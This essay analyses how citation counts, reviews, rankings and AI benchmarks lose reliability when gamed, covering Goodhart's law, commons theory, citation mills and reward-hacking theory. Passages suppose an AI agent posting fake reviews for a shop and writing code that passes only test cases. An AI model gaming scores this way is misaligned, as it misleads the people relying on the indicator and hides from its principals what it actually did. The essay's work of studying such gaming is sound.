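# How AI agents that optimize public metrics could degrade shared measures such as citations, reviews, rankings and benchmarks

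## Public indicators and why they can be called a commons

A public indicator is a published number or rank that people use to judge quality, though they did not produce it themselves. Examples include citation counts, star ratings, university rankings and the test scores of AI systems. A typical user is a professor on a hiring committee who looks up a candidate on Google Scholar, a search engine for academic literature, to see how often other papers have cited the candidate's work. The professor did not compile that number and has no practical way to check it.

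Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, emailed more than 30,000 faculty members at ten top-ranked universities in May 2023 to ask how they evaluate other scientists. Most of the 574 who replied consider citations when they judge candidates, and over 60% of that group take the figures from Google Scholar. Fewer than 2% of those contacted replied, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The practice also varies by institution. Baker (2025), in *The corrupting effects of academic citation metrics*, writes that hiring and promotion came to depend on such numbers in the 2000s, but that his own institution explicitly avoids counting citations.

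Even a suspicious committee member would have trouble noticing that many of an author's citations come from one paper, because Google Scholar lists the papers that cite a given work but not the works that a given paper cites. Ibrahim and colleagues found a three-page paper that cites one author 167 times. Someone who started from that author's profile would have to collect the citations to all 167 works before noticing that the same paper cited them all.

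An indicator is useful only while it tracks what it is meant to measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less informative once people gain by raising it, and people have long gamed citation counts and reviews. AI agents may change how much labor this takes. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser, a code environment or an account, and it can carry out many of the steps people use to inflate a public number.

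### Four kinds of indicator

| Indicator | Who produces the data | Who computes the score | Who relies on it | What it stands in for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation count | Authors, through their reference lists | Google Scholar, Scopus, Clarivate | Hiring committees, funders, other researchers | Influence on later research |
| Review score | Customers who leave stars and comments | The platform that lists the product | Shoppers, and sellers who compete for them | Quality of a product or service |
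| University ranking | Universities, survey respondents, citation databases | The ranking's publisher | Applicants, university managers, governments | Quality of an institution |
| AI benchmark | Test authors, who write the tasks, and AI systems, which answer them | Often the system's own developer, sometimes an outside tester | Buyers, funders, regulators | Ability on work outside the test |

Scopus, Clarivate and Google Scholar are indexing bodies, organizations that decide which publications and citations count. Scopus and Clarivate, unlike Google Scholar, select the journals they cover. University rankings are derived measures, computed partly from other indicators. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that citations factor into all the major rankings.

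A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes evaluation as "a shared measurement infrastructure" that developers use to assess themselves, consumers to choose, funders to allocate money and regulators to intervene. Developers therefore often help produce the scores they have a stake in. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that benchmarks are now used for marketing, so an uncertain measurement becomes a public claim about quality. According to *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (2025), a small group of technology firms and elite universities created the largest share of high-impact benchmarks.

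Readers of benchmarks are in much the same position as the hiring committee. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, found that papers often use one label, such as "accuracy" or "safety score", for measures that differ in what they count and in who or what judges the results. People who choose a benchmark rarely read the methods closely enough to notice, and go by its reputation and headline number instead.

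### The h-index and the journal impact factor

Committees and journals most often quote two figures computed from citations. One of them, the h-index, scores an individual researcher. Hirsch defined it in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* as the number *h* of a researcher's papers that have at least *h* citations each. A researcher whose five papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because four of the papers have at least four citations each but not all five have at least five. If the top paper went from 10 citations to 1,000, the index would stay at 4. Hirsch wanted this property because a few "big hits" with many co-authors can inflate a total citation count.

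The journal impact factor scores a journal. Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026) gives the calculation for 2025 as follows:

2025 impact factor = (citations in 2025 to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024) ÷ (articles and reviews it published in 2023 and 2024)

If a journal published 150 items in those two years, all of them articles or reviews, and publications from 2025 cite them 300 times, its impact factor is 300 ÷ 150 = 2.0. Thirty more citations would raise it to 2.2, and a single paper could supply them all by citing thirty of the journal's recent articles. The numerator also includes citations to items that the denominator leaves out, such as editorials.

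Clarivate justifies counting citations this way by calling each one "an acknowledgement of influence." If that is true of most citations, the impact factor is some indication of how much other researchers use a journal. But a reference that an author added as a favor or for a fee counts the same as any other, and readers can't tell the two kinds apart from the published figure of 2.2.

### Does the idea of a commons fit?

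In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the harm from overgrazing, so he bears only a small fraction of the −1 loss. Each herdsman reasons the same way and adds another animal, and together they ruin the pasture.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom helped correct this picture. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) criticizes Hardin for writing as if every jointly owned pasture were open to all. Under open access nobody has the right to exclude others, whereas under common property a defined group does, and many such groups have looked after fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for a long time. The paper also distinguishes a resource from the rules that govern it. It defines a common-pool resource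 as one that is hard to keep people from using and that each person's use reduces for others. A public good is equally hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves no less for anyone else.

By that test, an indicator looks at first like a public good, because a thousand committees can read the same citation count without using it up. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) classifies frontier AI benchmarks as public goods and draws the standard economic conclusion that the field will build too few of them, because the organization that pays for a good benchmark captures only part of its value.

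That explains a shortage of good indicators better than it explains the decay of existing ones. The use that matters for decay is contributing to an indicator, by citing, reviewing or submitting a score, because contributions can damage it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes a related point about benchmarks, which it counts as a commons because they need continual maintenance. Downloading a benchmark does not diminish it, but one that nobody maintains becomes contaminated as developers train models on its test data.

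Hardin's short passage on pollution is a closer comparison than the pasture, because it describes the tragedy in reverse, with people putting something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner who discharges waste into a river bears only a share of the harm, and that share is smaller than the cost of treating the waste. Similarly, an author who buys a false citation gets nearly all of the benefit, a better-looking profile, while citation counts in general become slightly less trustworthy. This harms every committee that reads them and every honest researcher who depends on being assessed correctly. Hardin also worried that crowding in national parks wears away the qualities that visitors come for, so that the parks remain but are less worth visiting. A polluted indicator likewise continues to be published and looks as precise as before, but is less reliable.

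The comparison is imperfect in two ways, and both make the problem harder. Smoke and dead fish are visible, whereas a polluted indicator may look healthier than ever, since the numbers go up. And a factory does not usually foul the river in order to beat the factory next door. Indicators mostly serve to compare people and products, so one seller's undeserved place at the top of a ranking pushes an honest seller down. The honest seller then has a reason to cheat simply to get back to where they were. (There is one mild restraint. Manipulation pays only while readers still trust the indicator, so manipulators as a group have an interest in its survival, but each of them alone has almost no effect on it.)

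### When a company owns the indicator

Many of these indicators belong to companies, so it may seem odd to call them a commons. Virginia Commonwealth University Libraries describes the impact factor as a proprietary metric that Clarivate owns and calculates. *Journal Impact Factor™*, a glossary entry for researchers by Miranda, Dumbalska and Parker, calls the calculation "proprietary and opaque." The formula is public, so this complaint applies most to the inputs, such as Clarivate's decisions about which journals to cover and which items to count. Review scores usually belong to the platform that displays them.

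According to Hess and Ostrom, the nature of a resource does not determine who owns it, and governments, communities, individuals and corporations can all own common-pool resources. Ownership is also a bundle of separate rights, including the rights to access the resource, manage it and exclude others. Nearly anyone can access the impact factor, because journals print it on their websites. Only Clarivate can manage it or exclude journals, for instance by withholding a journal's impact factor or dropping the journal from its index. The impact factor can therefore be both a shared resource that contributors can pollute and a private product whose readers have no vote on the rules. It would not meet Garrido-Merchán's stricter standard for commons *governance*, under which a defined community makes the decisions.

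Hess and Ostrom observe that some resources are open to all only because the legal owner fails to keep anyone out, and Google Scholar comes close to that description. Ibrahim and colleagues found that it indexes almost any document it finds online. They chose five authors with highly irregular profiles and looked them up in Scopus, where an independent board reviews the journals. In their peak year, the five had on average 96% fewer citations in Scopus than on Google Scholar, compared with 43% fewer for similar authors. Five hand-picked cases cannot show how common the problem is, but they suggest that controlling what gets indexed makes a difference.

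Even a diligent owner has only part of the incentive it needs to keep an indicator reliable. Clarivate would suffer if universities stopped believing in impact factors, but it isn't harmed when a department hires the wrong person because of one.

"Measurement commons" means the public indicators a community relies on, seen as a shared resource that each participant can degrade for private gain. The term does not appear to be established. The nearest equivalent is Garrido-Merchán's "knowledge and evaluation layer", which covers only AI. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar phrase for a different concern, that people who rely on AI will stop making the effort that builds general knowledge. "Commons" here refers to how the damage happens, and implies nothing about who owns the indicator or whether anyone governs it well.

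### Who is doing the gaming

People use "AI gaming the metrics" for at least three situations. Often it means a person using AI as a tool. Ibrahim and colleagues had ChatGPT write 20 papers under the name of a fictional researcher and uploaded them to websites that host unreviewed papers. Google Scholar then credited the researcher with 380 citations and an h-index of 19. (Twenty papers that each cited the other 19 would produce the same figures, although some of the references in the experiment were to papers that did not exist.) Ibrahim and colleagues chose the goal, made the accounts and uploaded the papers, so this was not the work of an AI agent.

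People may tell an agent to raise a score and let it choose the method. For example, a shop owner might ask an agent to raise the shop's average rating from 4.1 to 4.5. The agent might answer complaints faster and fix misleading product photos. It might also post its own reviews, since the instruction doesn't rule that out. The owner may never learn which of these actions changed the rating.

Finally, an agent may game a score that nobody told it to game. An agent asked to write a working program might find it easier to pass the tests with code that handles only the test cases. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues that models need no instruction to game an evaluation, because developers build benchmark results into what a model learns to pursue. The essay compares this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and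 changed how the car ran until the test was over. The comparison is imperfect because somebody at Volkswagen decided to cheat. The essay's main benchmark examples also give the argument too little support, since they concern test questions that leaked into the training data of GPT-4 and Llama 2. The GPT-4 leak was inadvertent, so it counts as contamination, in which false or spoiled entries reach an indicator's data without anyone intending to change the score.

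The differences matter most for deterrence. A journal or platform can threaten to punish a person who buys fake citations or reviews, which may work because that person knows what they are doing. The shop owner knows less and can honestly say that they only asked for a better rating. When an agent games a score unasked, the person who benefits may not have planned to cheat or known that it happened. A penalty announced in advance gives them little reason to behave differently unless it also makes them check what their agent did.

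## Why a measure loses information when it becomes a target

The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, in a half-joking footnote to a paper on monetary policy. He had earlier helped the Bank of England estimate how much money people hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for replacing direct limits on bank lending with control through interest rates. After the limits ended in 1971, banks competed hard for deposits, and the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart concluded that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

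Goodhart noticed that similar relationships were failing in many countries, and that the worst failure almost always involved whichever definition of money the central bank watched. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, describes a compatible finding from a 1985 comparison of developed economies. In each country, the definition of money that policy targeted was related to the economy differently from other definitions.

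Donald Campbell, a social scientist who studied how to evaluate government programs, made a broader claim in the same decade. The more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, he wrote, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures," and the more it will distort whatever it was supposed to monitor. One of his examples was police departments under pressure to solve a higher share of crimes. Some officers did not record a complaint until they had solved it. A burglar caught in the act could earn a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, probably including some he had not committed. Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal.

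According to *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), Campbell described people exploiting a measure, while Goodhart described an inference that fails when the rules change. The Bank of England's estimate could go wrong without British banks trying to fool anyone. The best-known wording, "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure," is Keith Hoskin's later paraphrase. It is stronger than either original, since both men described a tendency, and a measure can lose a good deal of information and still be useful.

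### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms that people tend to lump together as Goodhart's law. Several can operate at once.

In the *regressional* variant, nobody does anything wrong. A paper's citation count reflects its influence plus some luck, such as appearing just before its topic became fashionable. A committee that picks the most-cited paper from a large pile will probably pick one that was both good and lucky, so the paper's influence will usually be smaller than its count suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but the effect is fairly mild because the most-cited paper is still likely to be better than average.

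*Extremal* failures occur when selection reaches a range where the usual relationship between a measure and the quality it stands for no longer holds. Among papers with 5 to 50 citations, a higher count may be a fair sign that a paper changed how people think. Papers with 50,000 citations may mostly describe standard laboratory methods, which authors cite out of routine. If so, a funder who looked for original ideas by choosing the most cited papers would mostly find methods papers.

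The *causal* variant requires somebody to intervene. Suppose a department notices that its most influential researchers write many review articles, which summarize other people's work and attract citations, so it tells everyone to write reviews. Citations go up, but the department's influence on research doesn't. Journals had invited those researchers to write reviews because they were already influential. Nobody cheated, but the department mistook a result of influence for a cause of it.

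*Adversarial* failures come from people with goals of their own. An author who knows a committee will look at citation counts can buy citations. Sometimes the institution itself creates the motive, for instance by paying a bonus for each citation. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story in which British officials in India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

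Manipulation means deliberately raising an indicator without improving what it measures, and it belongs mainly to the adversarial variant. Even without manipulation, a citation index would still overrate papers that were cited often by luck.

### Effort moves toward what the score counts

A measure can also do harm when every entry in it is genuine. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Higher pay for a measured task draws attention away from the others. The paper's main example is a dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the basic skills the tests covered.

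The model partly supports the critics. The harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for a worker's time, the weaker the reward should be for the easily measured task. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no reward for results, even though some results can be measured well.

Researchers face a similar choice. Manheim points out that datasets and software are harder to cite than papers and earn less reward than their importance deserves. Someone who wants tenure may do better to keep data private and publish more papers from it. Even if all of that person's citations are honest, the count becomes a poorer guide to their overall contribution. The size of the effect depends on how much the tasks compete. If publishing a dataset brings in citations, a researcher has less reason to keep it private.

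### A score made of quality plus gaming

Differences in how well people game a measure matter more than how much they game it on average. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) describes each person by two traits. The *natural action* is what the person would do if nobody were judging, and *gaming ability* is how easily the person can push the visible result above that level. Observers see only the result, which mixes the two. As the stakes rise, the result reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

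The simplest version of this idea is

score = quality + gaming

If quality and gaming are independent, good researchers game neither more nor less than bad ones. In that case, if quality has a standard deviation (a measure of how widely it varies between people) of 1 and gaming has a standard deviation of *s*, the correlation between score and quality is 1 ÷ √(1 + *s*²).

| Standard deviation of gaming | Correlation of score with quality | Share of the variation in scores that comes from quality | Chance that the higher scorer of two people is the better one |
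|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 80% | 85% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.45 | 20% | 65% |

The last column also assumes that quality and gaming both follow a normal distribution. A coin toss would pick the better person half the time, so even the score in the bottom row is of some use. The loss is gradual, and readers could not tell from the published scores which row applies.

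It is a strong assumption that quality and gaming are independent. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives the example of a seller who pays for fake reviews. Less scrupulous sellers may also cut corners on their products, so the worst products may have the most fake reviews. If quality and gaming each have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 when the two are independent, but falls to 0.50 when their correlation is −0.5 and rises to 0.87 when it is +0.5.

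*Stakes and Signals*, a study of Brazilian students, shows why the sign matters. It compares similar students who took the same standardized test either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an admission exam for the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students was wider when the stakes were high, which is consistent with wealthier students paying for test preparation. Yet the high-stakes scores were more informative about later performance in college, presumably because whatever helps students prepare for a test also helps them at university. Being good at buying citations seems less likely to make someone a better scientist, so this result offers little reassurance about citation counts.

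Readers can partly protect themselves by trusting the score less, which also makes gaming less worthwhile. Frankel and Kartik work through a case in which quality and gaming ability vary equally. A naive reader gives each point of the score its full weight of 1. Once readers notice the gaming, they discount the score, people game less in response, and the weight settles at about 0.68. In the simple model above, this would raise the correlation between score and quality from 0.71 to 0.83.

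Readers would judge even more accurately if they all went down to 0.59, but each has a reason not to. A bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to its competitors. A hiring committee that discounted citations on its own would lose information and gain almost nothing, because authors build their profiles with thousands of committees in mind.

Each committee that acts on a citation count raises the reward for inflating it, so using the indicator does some harm. Frankel and Kartik show in *Muddled Information* that revealing people's actions to more observers can leave the existing observers worse informed.

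Making a score harder to game raises trust in it, which can partly undo the benefit. Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that the effect depends on how a market uses the score. If the score sets a price, such as a wage or loan terms, making it somewhat harder to game can increase gaming when gaming already accounts for most of the variation in scores. If the score only decides who gets a fixed number of places, making it harder to game always reduces average gaming.

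### When everyone games equally

Suppose every researcher has the same gaming ability and adds 20 false citations. Counts of 100, 80 and 60 become 120, 100 and 80, so the order and the gaps stay the same. In the model, the standard deviation of gaming is zero and the correlation stays at 1. A committee that ranks candidates loses no information, and the only waste is the time and money everyone spent on the extra 20.

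If gaming adds 20 citations to every researcher's count, their ranking stays the same, so the amount of gaming doesn't show how much information is lost. But the ranking is enough only if a promotion committee compares candidates solely with one another. If the committee requires 100 citations, a rule it adopted before the gaming started, a researcher who went from 80 to 100 now qualifies. The committee could raise the bar to 120 if it knew that everyone had added exactly 20, but it usually has no way to know.

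A measure also loses information when inflated scores reach the top of its scale. If two products rated 4.6 and 4.9 stars each gain half a star, both will show 5.0, the maximum, and shoppers can no longer tell from the ratings which is better.

Equal gaming preserves the ranking only if everyone takes part. A researcher who refuses to cheat and stays at 100 falls behind one who cheats to go from 90 to 110. Cheap AI agents could narrow or widen the gaps in people's ability to game a measure, depending on who uses them.

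### Why people game an indicator they all need

Gaming a measure can benefit each person who does it even if it leaves everyone worse off. Suppose 1,000 researchers share a citation index. Each can gain 10 units of career advantage by gaming it, after subtracting the effort involved. Each one who does so makes the index less reliable, which causes a total harm of 20 units, spread equally across all 1,000 researchers at 0.02 each.

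A researcher who games the measure gains 10, and their own share of that harm is 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02. Gaming therefore leaves them 9.98 better off, whatever the others do. If all 1,000 reason this way, each gains 10 but bears 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, ending up 10 worse off than if nobody had gamed. One honest researcher among 999 gamers does even worse, gaining nothing and losing 999 × 0.02 = 19.98.

This is Hardin's pasture with numbers, and the conclusion depends on several premises.

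| Premise | When it fails | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| The gain of 10 survives when everyone games | The gain is a higher rank, so the gains cancel out | Everyone ends up 20 worse off instead of 10 |
| The total harm from one gamer is larger than the gain | The harm is only 5 | Everyone in the group ends up 5 better off, though outsiders who rely on the index may lose |
| The harm falls thinly on many people | One participant bears more than half of it | That participant loses by gaming and has a reason to stop |
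| Each additional gamer does the same harm | Readers have already stopped trusting the index | More gaming does little harm, but it also brings no gain |
| Nothing makes gaming costly enough to deter people | A likely penalty or a high price uses up the gain | Gaming no longer pays |

The first premise often fails, because most indicators are used for comparison. When it fails, each person still has the same reason to game the indicator, but the group does even worse, unless the harm of 20 already includes the places that honest people lose to gamers.

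The third premise is more robust than it looks, because with these numbers a participant benefits from restraint only if it bears more than half of the harm. A publisher that owns most of the journals in a small field might do so. If each gamer caused a harm of 200, however, bearing more than 5% of it would be enough.

AI agents affect the last premise most directly. A researcher who would gain 15 from false citations but spend 16 in money and effort to get them has no reason to seek them. If an agent reduces the money and effort needed to 5, the researcher would gain 10 overall.

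### Telling gaming from improvement

Sometimes a target works as intended. Suppose a university starts counting citations toward promotion. One researcher writes clearer abstracts and shares her data, and more people use her work. Another swaps citations with friends. Each gains 30 citations, and the gains look the same on their profiles.

Telling them apart takes evidence from outside the indicator, such as whether other researchers used the data. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a paper on AI systems, proposes comparing the score with an independent assessment of the task. If the score rises while assessed performance falls, something has gone wrong. The paper does not treat this as the only warning sign, since an exploit can also raise the score without changing performance. It recommends reporting both numbers because the gap between them depends on the units,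 so a gap of 30 citations cannot be compared with a gap of half a star.

A target can also improve quality while making the score worse at telling people apart. For example, a citation target could prompt every researcher in a department to do somewhat better work, and prompt some of them to game their counts as well. Research would improve, but citation counts would become a worse guide to who is best. Frankel and Kartik deliberately exclude this possibility by treating all effort to raise the score as pure gaming, so their model is too pessimistic wherever a target motivates useful work.

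### The argument that reward hacking is inevitable

*Reward hacking* is the machine version of this problem: an AI system raises the score its developers train or test it on without doing what they wanted. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that no training method can eliminate reward hacking. They assume that good work has at least two aspects, that the evaluation doesn't cover all of them, that the system responds to how it is evaluated, and that its resources are finite.

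The proof treats the system as if it gave each aspect of its work a weight. Let *w* be how much an aspect really matters, *r* the reward the evaluation attaches to it, and λ a number between 0 and 1 for how far the evaluation, as opposed to the real goal, drives the system's behavior. The weights are

scored aspect: λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*

unscored aspect: (1 − λ)*w*

Unscored aspects of the work lose weight relative to scored ones, so they get less effort than they would if effort were divided in the best way, and the work as a whole is worse than it could be. Wang and Huang acknowledge that this is Holmstrom and Milgrom's result in a new setting.

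The proof leaves open whether the loss is large or too small to notice. Suppose a coding system has 100 units of effort to divide between passing tests, which the evaluation scores, and writing maintainable code, which it doesn't. The two matter equally, the reward for passing tests equals its true importance (*r* = *w* = 1), and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 50–50. With λ at 0.5, the system spends 80 units on passing tests, and total quality is about 5% below the best possible. With λ at 0.1, it spends about 55 units on tests and the loss is only 0.1%, though the theorem still holds.

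In the proof's example, all 80 units go into real work on passing the tests, so the result applies to neglect of what the evaluation misses, not to fabricated results or false citations. The proof also assumes that λ is above zero, which rules out a system that has fully adopted its developers' goal. Wang and Huang accept that the argument fails if the evaluation covers every aspect of quality, as formal verification of software might sometimes do. The argument is also weaker if work on scored aspects improves the unscored ones.

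Wang and Huang's second result concerns AI agents that use tools. Each tool and each interacting pair of tools adds something to evaluate. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 20 tools form 190, so unless spending on evaluation keeps pace with the number of pairs, the share of quality it covers shrinks toward zero as tools are added. This follows from their assumptions, but their further conclusion that hacking gets worse without limit is doubtful. Their first result shows only that some distortion exists, not that it grows as coverage falls.

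The loss can shrink when fewer aspects are scored. With 100 equally important aspects, λ still at 0.5, and the same rewards and square-root returns as before, scoring 50 aspects reduces total quality by about 5%. Scoring just one reduces it by about 0.5%, since only that aspect attracts extra effort. If the reward on that single aspect were 100 times as large, the loss would be about 80%. A reward that large may be realistic when everything depends on one number, but it is an additional assumption.

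Wang and Huang also conjecture, without proof, that a sufficiently capable system would go beyond neglecting what the evaluation misses and start making its work harder to evaluate. Because their model has only one developer and one system, it does not show that a shared indicator such as a citation count must decay. They leave settings with many agents to future work.

Other theoretical work suggests that "inevitable" needs qualifying. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022. They call a substitute goal *unhackable* if no change in behavior can raise the score on it while lowering the score on the true goal. When the range of possible behaviors is broad enough, the only useful unhackable substitutes are equivalent to the true goal. If a system can choose only from a finite list of behaviors, a useful unhackable substitute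 that isn't equivalent to the true goal always exists, under a mild technical condition, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find it.

The size of the distortion can also depend on how people select. A common way to get a better answer from a language model is to generate many candidates and keep the one that an automatic scorer rates highest. The more candidates there are, the more the winner's high score is due to the scorer's mistakes, which is the regressional variant again. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) analyzes this method assuming that the mistakes follow a normal distribution. Under that assumption, the scorer's expected error on the winning answer grows without limit as candidates are added, but stays below a fixed ceiling if the choice is partly random and only leans toward higher scores.

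## False citations, bought, manufactured and accidental

Citation counts are the best-documented case of a public indicator that people manipulate, partly because anyone who can open a paper can read its reference list. However, the list does not show why a reference was included.

### How much organization each form needs

A researcher can add to their own citation count without anyone's help by citing their own papers. Some self-citation is normal because researchers build on their earlier work, and whether it is excessive is a matter of degree. An index can easily check for it by calculating what share of an author's citations come from the author's own papers. Ibrahim and colleagues created a fictional researcher whose citations all came from papers under the same name. The character would have failed this check, but Google Scholar listed it as the 36th most cited scientist working on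 fake news.

A citation ring is a group whose members cite one another or get other people to cite them. Members who review papers can pressure authors for citations, because authors who want to be published have a reason to please their reviewers. *Uncovering a "citation ring"* (Fisch, 2026) describes allegations about a very productive computer scientist and his co-authors. According to the economist María de los Ángeles Oviedo García, members of the group served as journal editors and reviewers, passed review assignments to one another, and insisted that authors cite the group's work. The computer scientist denies any coordination or pressure. If the allegations are true, many of the false citations are in genuine papers by people outside the ring, so a search for authors who cite each other would miss them.

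In citation stacking, two or more journals cite one another enough to distort their metrics, usually with some cooperation from editors. *Can open citation data detect citation stacking?* (2026) looks for unusual citation flows between pairs of journals and compares the results with the journals that Clarivate has penalized for stacking. The flagged pairs showed independent warning signs far more often than similar unflagged pairs. But a society's journal and its companion, or journals that serve the same region, may also cite each other heavily for good reasons, so the paper treats a flag as a reason for experts to look closer. The study also had few confirmed cases to work with, since Clarivate had named only 15 pairs.

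A citation mill is a service that sells citations, usually by producing papers whose purpose is to cite its customers. It needs more organization than any other form, because somebody has to write the papers, publish them where they will be indexed, and recruit buyers. But a buyer needs less than a ring member does, because anyone who can pay the fee can take part, even without co-authors, an editorial post or influence over a journal.

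### Fifty citations for a researcher who did not exist

Researchers had received emails offering money for citations, but those could have been scams. Nobody had shown that the offers were real before Ibrahim and colleagues tested such a service.

Ibrahim and colleagues collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles, starting from those of two team members and following links to co-authors ten steps out. They then searched for authors who had at least 200 citations and ten publications, and whose citations had jumped at least tenfold in one year, with the jump supplying at least a quarter of their total. In the end, they examined 114 authors with highly irregular profiles. That number can't be used to estimate how many people buy citations, because the search would miss anyone whose count rose gradually and could also pick up an honest author who had a sudden success.

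One of these profiles led to an account on ResearchGate, a networking site where researchers upload their work. The account was full of poor papers that repeatedly cited its owner, and it was linked to a website that advertised a citation-boosting service. The team wrote to the service as the fictional researcher and bought 50 citations, which appeared in five papers.

Four of the five papers appeared consecutively in the same special issue of a chemistry journal, although they discussed fake news. Two of the five mentioned none of their listed references in the main text, and the other three left out between 69% and 90% of theirs. Other people seem to have bought citations too. One author received the same 18 citations from all five papers. When the team mapped the journal's other papers from that year, it found eight that each cited the same 33 works by one author, for a total of 264 citations.

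The repetition is meant to raise a scientist's h-index. In an extreme case, Ibrahim and colleagues found a scientist who received exactly 45 citations from each of 45 papers, or 2,025 in a single year. If all 45 papers cite the same 45 works, each work gains 45 citations, which is enough to give the scientist an h-index of at least 45. The same 2,025 citations to a single work would support an h-index of only 1.

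The same repetition makes bulk citations easier to find. The team proposed a *c²-index*, the largest number *n* such that *n* papers each cite a scientist at least *n* times. Most scientists score 1, because no paper cites them more than once. In a database of more than 200 million papers, only about 1% of scientists with at least 100 citations scored above 12. The five suspicious authors the team studied most closely scored between 23 and 45.

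A high score can be innocent, since papers in a field often cite many works by its founder, and some Nobel laureates score above 40. The team therefore multiplied each score by the share of the scientist's citations that come from these heavily citing papers. A scientist with a c²-index of 40 who gets 10% of all citations that way scores 4 on the adjusted measure. No Nobel laureate scored above 2, while 485 scientists scored 5 or more, including four already exposed in public scandals. Those four cases are too few to establish how often the measure wrongly flags an honest scientist. If universities started to use it, mills would also have a reason to spread their citations across more papers.

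The purchase shows that at least one company delivers what it advertises. Estimates of how common manipulation is depend heavily on what counts as manipulation. In a 2022 study cited in *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), Wren and Georgescu examined more than 20,000 biomedical authors and concluded that up to about 16% may have manipulated reference lists to some degree. That figure includes manipulation that didn't involve buying citations.

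### Papers written by machine to cite customers

The mill in that experiment still placed most of its citations in a journal. But a paper written only to cite other papers does not have to appear in a journal if an index includes papers from sites where anyone can upload a file. A language model can write such a paper in minutes.

In *From Content Creation to Citation Inflation*, Al-Sinani and Mitchell (2025) tested whether a fake paper could inflate citation metrics. While researching cybersecurity, they had noticed clusters of thin, repetitive papers by authors they could not verify, who kept citing one another. They generated a fake paper with AI, cited some of the suspect publications in it, and uploaded it to ResearchGate. The paper passed the site's checks, stayed public, and contributed to higher scores on the h-index and the i10-index, which counts an author's papers with at least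 ten citations.

One paper can raise an author's h-index only if the author is near a threshold. Suppose a researcher has four papers with five citations each and a fifth paper with four. The h-index is 4, and a single new citation to the fifth paper raises it to 5. The experiment shows that the method can work, but does not measure how many people use it.

Erdoğan and colleagues studied what appears to be the real trade. One member of the team found a paper on Google Scholar that falsely listed them as an author. The paper was on a subject that member worked on, but it made no sense, and the other supposed authors did not exist at the institutions it gave. The team traced the paper to a ResearchGate account with hundreds of publications, and then found four similar accounts that had published together with the first.

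The five accounts had uploaded 2,988 papers. Those dated before about 2022 mostly looked legitimate and had many authors. The team suspects that the account holders uploaded other people's papers to pass as co-authors. The later papers came out at a rate of several a month, usually with co-authors whom the team could not trace, and often consisted of loosely connected bullet points or very short paragraphs. The team estimates that roughly 1,000 of the papers served to boost citations and that the rest made the accounts look credible.

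To find the customers, Erdoğan and colleagues looked for papers with identical reference lists. Even close colleagues who write about the same problem rarely cite exactly the same works. The search turned up 240 groups of two or more papers whose lists matched completely. The team then worked out what share of an author's ResearchGate citations came from these groups. The authors who benefited most were as follows:

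| Total citations | Citations from the groups | Share from the groups | Citations that remain without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 22 | 81% | 5 |
| 90 | 52 | 58% | 38 |
| 42 | 24 | 57% | 18 |
| 436 | 224 | 51% | 212 |
| 110 | 49 | 45% | 61 |

The 81% figure is for an author with only 27 citations. The fourth row is more striking because that author had 436 citations, which could pass for a respectable record in many fields, and about half of them came from papers with duplicate reference lists. The team had also seen other suspicious papers citing this author but had not yet collected them.

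Identical lists might occur by chance in honest research, so the team ran the same search on almost 35,000 papers in high-energy physics. It found 309 groups, about 0.9 for every 100 papers, compared with 8 for every 100 on ResearchGate. Most of the physics groups were very small. Some were probably false matches, because the physics data records only citations to other papers in the collection. Two papers that cite the same two papers in the collection would look identical even if their other citations differed.

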